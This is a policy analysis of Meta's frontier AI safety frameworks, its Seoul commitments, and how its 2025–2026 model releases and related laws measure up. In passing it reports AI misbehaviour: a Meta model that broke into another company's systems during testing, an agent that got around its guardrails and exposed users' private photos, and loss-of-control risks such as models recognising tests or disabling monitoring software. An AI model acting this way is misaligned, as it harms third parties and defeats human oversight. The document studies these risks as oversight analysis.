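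**Transparency (VII).** Meta planned to keep publishing model cards and research papers. It did not promise to publish the risk level it assigned to each model, which readers would most need in order to see the framework working. It also withheld the details of its scenarios and did not say whether it would share them with the US government, although paragraph VII expects companies to share such details with trusted parties as appropriate.

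Commitment VIII of the Seoul text asks companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, including in checking whether a company follows its own framework. Under Meta's framework, outside experts could join threat modelling workshops, red-teaming and uplift assessments "where appropriate", and the public could test open models after their release. Meta did not say whether outsiders would check its adherence to the framework, although stating that none would have met that part of the commitment.

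### The argument for open release

In its newsroom post, Meta argues for open source before describing the framework. It calls open-sourcing AI "not optional" and "essential for cementing America's position" in technology, economic growth and national security. This is an odd introduction to a framework for identifying models that Meta must not release, because a commitment to hold back dangerous models makes open release optional in at least some cases.

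In the framework, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly "in line with the processes" the document sets out. It argued that publishing weights helps people understand how a model works, and lets the wider research community assess its abilities and improve the methods for measuring risk. These benefits are real, but they come only after release. The main text does not mention that an open release is irreversible. Meta promises there to consider how people might enhance a model's abilities, but does not promise to test, before release, what attackers could do by retraining the model.

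Meta also included a section on assessing benefits. It acknowledged that benefits are as hard to measure as risks, that results emerge gradually, and that their value depends on judgement. It concluded that considering both benefits and risks would help it choose safeguards that reduce significant risks "without also eliminating the benefits".

The Seoul commitments don't forbid or discourage open release, and one of the practices they restate is using frontier AI to help with the world's greatest challenges. Companies can weigh a model's benefits as they please when its risks are below the thresholds. The text says companies may define those thresholds using a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the deployment context and "other relevant risk factors", but it doesn't list benefits. Once a risk is intolerable and no safeguard can reduce it, paragraph IV makes no exception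 for a model's benefits.

Meta's framework is unclear about whether benefits can justify releasing a high-risk model. Meta wrote that it would consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to release any model "below the critical threshold." This includes high-risk models, which the framework's table of risk levels bars from release. If the benefits of a high-risk model could outweigh its dangers, Meta would be breaking the Seoul commitments by its own classification. The better reading is that the ban takes precedence, because it is more specific and Meta repeated it in the section on evaluation. On that reading, Meta would consider benefits only when deciding how to release moderate-risk models, which the Seoul commitments permit.

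An open model mostly benefits Meta and the developers and companies that use it, but a successful attack could harm people who never used it. In its section on benefits, Meta treats both as effects on "society" and doesn't consider whether a company should be the one to accept a risk on other people's behalf.

### Other companies' frameworks and the critics

METR checked each of the twelve policies for nine elements, such as thresholds, weight security and conditions for halting deployment. Adding up its results puts Meta near the top.

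| Company | Elements present (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 9 |
| Amazon, Meta | 8 |
| Magic | 7 |
| Naver, xAI | 5 |
| Cohere, Nvidia | 3 |

The one element Meta lacked was a concrete timetable for its evaluations, which nine of the other companies had. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a vague security rule counted as much as a detailed one. The comparison is good evidence that Meta wrote the same kind of document as its competitors, but it doesn't show that the document would constrain Meta as much as theirs would constrain them.

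Meta's framework covered a narrower range of risks than most of the other eleven policies. Eight of them covered loss of control, autonomous models or the automation of AI research, while Meta mentioned automated AI research only as something that could strengthen a model's other abilities. Meta also left out radiological and nuclear weapons, as did G42, although seven of the policies covered them and the White House pledge on red-teaming includes radiological weapons.

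The Center for AI Policy commended Meta for keeping its promise to publish the framework and for considering both state and non-state attackers. It objected mainly that the framework dealt only with misuse. It found this strange when experts expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to be a major trend of 2025.

Meta explained in the framework that it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent dangers instead of theoretical risks that its technology might never pose. It also insisted on scenarios it could simulate, and in early 2025 there were few good ways to simulate a loss of control. That was a defensible reason to put misuse first, but a weaker reason to leave everything else out, since most of its competitors wrote at least a provisional threshold. The testing incident that Meta disclosed in August 2026 also supports the critics, because its model broke into another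 company's systems without any malicious user, while the framework's scenarios all involve people who set out to do harm.

Another complaint, in *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, was that the document contained "no details on risk assessment". This is a little unfair, because Meta described the stages of assessment and the types of test. But it did not say which tests it would run, what scores would worry it, or how it would test a model that users could retrain. Meta had already argued that evaluation is a "nascent science" and that a fixed set of tests would soon be out of date. It could still have published provisional tests and replaced them later, as xAI did in a draft that set example scores on named benchmarks. That would have given outsiders specific scores to challenge, although the scores would probably have been wrong.

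### Verdicts

**Meta met its Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework.** The framework came out on time, focused on severe risks, set out thresholds and committed Meta not to develop or deploy a model it could not make safe enough.

In paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, on risk thresholds, companies agreed to identify risks that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Meta's critical level meets this commitment only if one accepts Meta's view that a model's danger becomes tolerable once attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

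## Whether later releases followed the framework

In its framework, Meta made promises about models it had not yet released. Paragraphs IV, VI and VII of the Seoul commitments cover withholding unsafe models, assigning responsibility and reporting publicly. For each release, outsiders can therefore look for the risk level Meta assigned, the evidence for it and the people who approved it.

| Release | Risk level Meta published | Who decided |
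|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, April 2025 | None | Not named |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, 2026 | Same as Muse Spark | Same two posts, under the 2026 framework |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Same two posts, under the 2026 framework |
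| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Apparently none | Not named |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Apparently none | Not named |

Meta seems to have published risk levels only for models it hosts, and none for models whose weights it gave away.

### Llama 4

Llama 4 came out two months after the framework, and the hacking tests in its model card follow the framework's new method of working back from a catastrophe. Meta concluded that the model did not plausibly enable a catastrophe, which implies a moderate rating, but it didn't give a rating for hacking or for weapons.

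This did not break the framework, because in 2025 Meta had promised only that a "leadership team" would approve each release, not that it would publish its ratings. It is still a poor start under paragraph VII, because outsiders cannot tell whether the team met, what it saw or whether it asked for more tests.

Meta could also argue that the framework did not apply to Llama 4 Maverick, since its glossary covered only models that exceed the most advanced ones and Maverick trailed well behind them. Llama 4 Behemoth, the larger model that Meta previewed at the same time, was more likely to be covered. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* (2025) quotes Meta calling it "one of the smartest LLMs in the world" and a teacher for its new models, meaning that smaller models learned from its output, so Meta was already using Behemoth in its own work. The framework covered development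 as well as release, but Meta doesn't seem to have published a risk level for Behemoth either.

### The April 2026 revision

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to exceed Meta's own models or the most advanced ones in a risk area, those at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous, or those trained with at least 10^26 operations |
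| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| High risk | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario, without enabling one in full | Could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| What follows | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Critical risk | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate this | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate this |
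| What follows | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| Who may use a high-risk model's weights | A core research team | Unspecified; "heightened access controls" |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

The new definition of covered models is a clear improvement for a company that often trails the leaders. It covers a new Meta flagship that is more dangerous than Meta's previous one, even if several rivals are ahead of it.

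The main risk test is also stricter. It now covers models that substantially contribute to an outcome, meaning they are "a material factor" in it, whereas the old test covered only uniquely enabling models, which had to be "an essential controlling factor". If a criminal group could break into a company with either of two AI models, neither is essential, because the group could use the other, but each is a material factor in the attacks that use it. The new test also fixes a flaw in the old one, under which a model able to carry out a whole scenario could fall outside the definition of high risk.

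The changes from "Do not release" and "Stop development" matter less than the labels suggest. Under the 2025 text, Meta could already release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and could resume developing a critical one once it had identified adequate safeguards. The 2026 text sets the same condition for release and adds that Meta must have put the safeguards in place and validated them. Meta also dropped the step that let it add a new threat scenario after a model had crossed the critical threshold and then rate the model again.

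Meta's wording on development, though, is inconsistent. Its table of thresholds allows work on a critical model to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase Meta doesn't define, while the explanation that follows requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The first version would give a company under pressure to finish a training run more room to continue.

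Some other changes weakened the framework. Meta replaced the 2025 rule that only a core research team could use a high-risk model with a much vaguer requirement for "heightened access controls". However, it now bases security on a model's risk rating before safeguards are applied, which closes a gap in the 2025 rules for hosted models.

Meta also only partly dealt with the problem that the baseline rises as other companies release models. It stopped counting general-purpose AI among the existing tools when deciding whether a catastrophe would be new. But under its glossary, the control group in an uplift study can still use "existing AI models", so the baseline in those studies can still rise.

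#### New risk areas

Meta lists two outcomes under loss of control: people can no longer evaluate an AI system before deployment, or they can no longer monitor it in operation. A model could cause the first, for example, by recognising tests and behaving differently in them, and the second by disabling the software that monitors it. Meta explained that many routes to disaster involve these failures, so measuring them is more practical than guessing at every possible disaster.

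Meta put three more subjects in a category for further research and set no thresholds for them: radiological and nuclear weapons, AI control of physical machinery such as drones, and a model's escape from containment. The last includes a model copying itself, which the companies that made the White House commitments had promised in 2023 to test for. Nearly three years later, Meta had named self-replication as a possible catastrophic risk but had no threshold for it.

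#### Open release

In the 2025 framework, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly. The 2026 version omits this, though Meta still describes openness as a benefit and lists open release as one way to deploy a model.

The more important change is in testing. When Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it now promises to train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it, and to judge whether its safeguards would hold up against attackers who can retrain the model. This answers the main criticism of Meta's Llama testing, that Meta didn't report results for altered models. Meta must also update its safety report when it releases the weights of a hosted model.

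Meta did not explain which safeguards could survive retraining. Its worked example for biological weapons is a refusal test called BioTIER, on which a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% under typical attacks. These thresholds may suit an app that also monitors its users, but they provide very little assurance for published weights.

#### The reasons Meta gave

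Under the Seoul text, companies should disclose changes to their approach, "including their reasons", through public updates. In its new framework, Meta similarly promised to publish a justification with each update and record it in a change log.

The change log is accurate and useful. It lists the softer labels for high and critical models but gives no reason for them or any other change. It also omits the new tests for open release, which Meta had good reason to publicize, and the end of the core-team rule.

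In its launch-day post, Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said it had added loss of control because models were gaining autonomy. The post did not mention the new labels. In the framework, Meta said it had postponed covering nuclear weapons because attackers lack materials more than expertise. It apparently did not explain why it changed its rules.

Meta may also have made an earlier revision. AGORA's copy of Meta's original framework is labeled "Version 1.1" and dated 3 February 2025, but the change log has only an "initial version" from that day. The difference may be a corrected typing error, which Meta would not be expected to explain, but the log isn't enough to confirm this.

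### Muse Spark and its updates

Muse Spark is the best evidence that Meta uses its framework. In the model's safety report, Meta rated each risk area and published most of the test results behind the ratings. It rated the risks from hacking and loss of control moderate or lower, so the release depended mainly on the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

Meta's hacking assessment of Muse Spark followed the steps in the new framework closely. Meta first gives a model simple challenges, each with a single target and few defences. If the model solves at least 75% of any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and must test it on realistic attacks before deploying it. Muse Spark solved 65% of the CyBench challenges on single attempts, so with ten attempts it very probably reached 75% in at least one category. Meta then tested it on ten harder scenarios,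 none of which it solved, and rated it moderate risk or lower.

Meta also disclosed that the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk determined the ratings after consulting the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. Naming these posts is better than referring to an unnamed leadership team. Meta also promises in the framework to give the director enough staff, money and computing power, which the 2025 version did not mention.

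A weakness of this arrangement is that the director reports to the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, whose job is to build and ship Meta's models. Under one passage of the framework, either of them can approve a deployment, while under another the director needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Staff can report breaches of the framework in confidence, but the reports go to the same two people and Meta's internal governance team. Meta's board has general oversight of compliance, but the framework gives it no vote on releases.

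#### Thresholds published the day before launch

A threshold constrains a company only if the company sets it before seeing the test results. Meta dated its new thresholds one day before the launch, after it had tested early versions of Muse Spark and given them to a small share of its users.

For loss of control, Meta's example of an acceptable score on a test of harmful actions in staged conflicts is "at most 50%". Muse Spark scored just under that limit, while two of its three rivals scored zero. Meta's example threshold for a test of honesty under pressure was low enough for every model in its comparison to pass.

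| Test | Meta's example limit | Muse Spark | Weakest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in staged conflicts | At most 50% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Honesty under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% | 44.1% |
| Refusal of hazardous biology requests | At least 80% | 98.0% | 59.2% |

This doesn't prove that Meta chose the limits to fit the model. The first two apply only once a model reaches certain abilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours, and Meta presents all three as examples that it may revise. But Meta gave no reason for choosing 50%, and a limit that allows harmful actions in half of the test conflicts is hard to defend when two competitors had none.

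As far as anyone can tell, Meta did not release a model under the new framework that the old one would have blocked. The late revision weakens the credibility of the thresholds more than it calls the release decision into question.

#### What the reports had to contain

The 2026 framework lists what Meta must publish with each covered release, including its ratings, the reasons for them, the performance of comparable models and an overview of weight security. The Muse Spark report has all of these. The security overview describes a central inventory of every copy of the weights, sensitivity scores for saved versions, limits on who can read or change them, and continuous monitoring for theft. That is more than Meta had published before, but it doesn't specify which attackers the defences should stop.

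Meta also promised to publish a model spec describing how its models should behave, and to test whether they follow it. In April it tested Muse Spark against an internal specification rather than a public one.

Meta continued to publish ratings in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* and its report on Muse Spark 1.1. It is unclear whether it published equivalent reports for versions 1.2 and 1.3. The framework requires a new report only if a version uses substantially more computing power, crosses a threshold or becomes materially better at something dangerous. Meta decides whether a version meets any of these conditions.

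The August 2026 testing incident is harder to judge. In the framework, Meta promised to update a report promptly when circumstances materially change its risk assessment, such as a "major incident" involving the model. Meta disclosed the intrusion one month after rating Muse Spark 1.1 moderate or lower for loss of control, and The Information attributed the intrusion to that version. Meta does not appear to have published an updated report.

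Meta could answer that a contractor's setup error caused the intrusion and that its loss-of-control thresholds concern evaluation and monitoring, not containment. That answer is consistent with the framework's text. But if the intrusion didn't change Meta's assessment, the company should publicly explain why.

### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer, the 30-billion-parameter open model, came with far less documentation. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes "standard alignment" for refusing harmful requests, along with policies on the risks of AI agents. Meta doesn't seem to have published a risk level for the model or named who approved it.

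The framework probably didn't require either. Muse Glimmer is much weaker than the hosted Muse Spark models on general benchmarks, so it was unlikely to exceed Meta's existing models in a dangerous area, and Meta is unlikely to have used 10^26 operations to train a model that size.

The new definition has a gap because it compares a model with everything Meta has built, including models the public can use only through Meta's servers. For an open release, the more useful comparison is with what people could already download from Meta. By that standard, Muse Glimmer was a large advance, since it far outscored Llama 4 Maverick on general benchmarks. Under the new definition, a company could release a long series of open models, each a little weaker than its hosted flagship, and never have to rate any of them.

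### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that it has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and that Meta calls it the most powerful open-weight model from a US company. It can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta based it on Muse Spark 1.2 and kept its strongest models, called Muse Wonder, on its own services.

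This release is the first real test of the framework's rules on open weights. The framework very probably covers the model, which descends from one that Meta had rated high risk before safeguards. Meta's safety case for the original Muse Spark relied on refusals and monitoring, so it does not apply to weights that people run and retrain themselves.

According to Mint, Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and said the model had passed release criteria drawn from its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Neither statement shows how the model performed after someone had deliberately retrained it on dangerous material, which is the test Meta promised in April. Meta had also put off its full assessment of new biological weapons until a later deployment called for one, and publishing the weights probably calls for it more than any other deployment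 would.

There are ways that Meta could have brought the risk down honestly:

- It could have removed dangerous material from the training data, so that there was less for an attacker to recover. Meta said in April that it filters the data its models learn from.
- Its tests could have shown that even a retrained copy falls short of the threat scenarios.
- It could have found that attackers gain little because similar open models already exist. In Meta's own comparison, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark Open on one coding test by 85 to 76.4.

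The last argument is weaker under the 2026 framework than under the old one, at least for hacking, where Meta now measures an attack against what is feasible without frontier AI. Without a published risk assessment, outsiders can't tell whether Meta relied on any of these arguments.

It is also unclear from the name whether the framework is the April document under a new title, a third version, or a separate set of internal rules. If Meta replaced the April framework, it should publish a change log and explain why.

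### The delayed Muse agent

On 15 September 2026, in response to calls for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". He argued that each company can set a safe pace by itself, and that Meta had done so without asking its competitors to go first. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post.

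He meant Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel for its user, rather than a new model. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September, as ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, confirmed the delay in a Reuters story, which Arab News published as *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*. He said Meta had put off the launch in April to make the product more secure, and that the extra work had let it "cross the threshold" for public release.

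The delay seems genuine, and Meta had good reason for it. Muse Spark resisted planted instructions poorly in the April tests, but this mattered less while its app couldn't connect to users' accounts. The agent can connect to them, so releasing it in April would have exposed users to this weakness. Meta added protections, including a second agent that watches the first and sometimes makes it ask for permission.

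But this is poor evidence that the framework works. The framework covers catastrophic risks, while the agent's most likely failures are leaked photographs and unwanted payments. The framework does commit Meta to testing how easily outsiders can hijack a model, but neither Zuckerberg nor Shah mentioned a risk rating, a threat scenario or a decision by the two responsible officers. The "threshold" Shah described appears to be a product standard that Meta hasn't published. Reuters also reported that staff were still finding serious flaws in the week of the launch. In one case, the agent got around its guardrails and exposed a user's private iCloud photographs.

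The episode shows that Meta will hold back a product over security, at some commercial cost, but not what Meta would do if a model it wanted to release crossed one of the framework's thresholds and its safeguards failed.

### Which promises became law

When Meta published its first framework, no law required it to follow the document. That has partly changed.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. At or before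 the release of a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The duties for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market then, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold Llama 3.1 405B passed in 2024. It exempts many free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk, so publishing the weights would not free Meta's largest models from these duties.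 In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

| What Meta promised in Seoul | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required | Not required |
| Follow it | Required | Must assess and reduce systemic risks, with or without a framework |
| Explain changes to it | Required within 30 days | Not required |
| Report publicly on how it manages risk | Summary with each new frontier model | Mostly to regulators, not the public |
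| Refuse to release a model it can't make safe | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Must reduce systemic risks |

SB 53 makes much of the Seoul text enforceable, but the company writes the rules it must obey. Meta could weaken its thresholds and still comply with the law if it published a justification. The duty to explain changes is therefore very important, and Meta handled it worse than any other part of the Seoul commitments.

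Whether the law covered Muse Spark depends on how much computing power Meta used to train it, which Meta hasn't made public. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that it can now match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power, so a model's capabilities are no longer a good guide to how much Meta used. If Muse Spark exceeded the law's threshold, Meta had to publish a justification for the April framework by early May, and the model's safety report, dated 20 days after launch, was late unless Meta had published an earlier version.

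SB 53's incident-reporting rules probably wouldn't have covered the August intrusion, because they apply mostly to events that injure people or involve catastrophic harm.

#### Meta's refusal to sign the EU code

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives developers an agreed way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

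Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He noted that large European companies had asked the Commission to delay the rules, and warned that the rules would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the businesses that wanted to build on it.

Kaplan had a point about scope, since the code's safety chapter includes measures the Act doesn't spell out, such as a detailed written framework and, in many cases, outside evaluators. Companies can reasonably worry that regulators will come to judge everyone by a voluntary code. The Commission replied that signing was optional, but that companies that didn't sign would have to prove compliance another way and could face closer scrutiny.

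The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta declined to sign, mostly elaborates on what Meta had promised in Seoul, including a framework, risk thresholds and protection for model weights. Meta could have signed only that chapter, as xAI did, if its objections were mainly to the chapters on copyright or transparency.

Meta's refusal looks odder in light of its 2026 framework. The framework's rule for updates, which applies every twelve months, or sooner if Meta has "reasonable grounds" to think that the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence has been materially undermined, closely resembles a clause in the code. Its threshold of 10^26 operations and its promise to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use resemble SB 53. Meta names neither law in the document. It seems to have accepted much of the substance while declining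 to make an additional promise to a regulator. That position is coherent for a company worried about liability, but it is less reassuring for others.

The White House commitments last only until similar regulations come into force, and SB 53 overlaps with the pledges on public reporting and weight security. Meta could argue that those two pledges have lapsed, at least for the models the law covers, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

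### Verdicts

**Meta's adherence to its framework is not verifiable.** For the hosted Muse Spark models, Meta published ratings, evidence and the job titles of the people who decided, and its process matched the framework reasonably well. If those were its only releases, the verdict would be "met". But Meta published no rating for Llama 4, and apparently none for Muse Glimmer or Muse Spark Open. Muse Spark Open matters most, because the framework promises tests of a retrained model and an updated report when a hosted model becomes an open one. If Meta publishes the test results and the updated report, the verdict could change to "met". If it has not done the tests, it has broken its framework on its most consequential release so far.

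**Meta missed its commitment to explain changes to the framework.** It published the new version with an accurate list of most changes, and it explained why it added loss of control. It did not explain why it replaced "Do not release" and "Stop development", or why it dropped the rule that only a core team may use a high-risk model. It called the whole document "more rigorous", which describes the changes but doesn't explain them. Meta may have had good reasons, since some of the new rules are stricter, and it could have given them in a paragraph.
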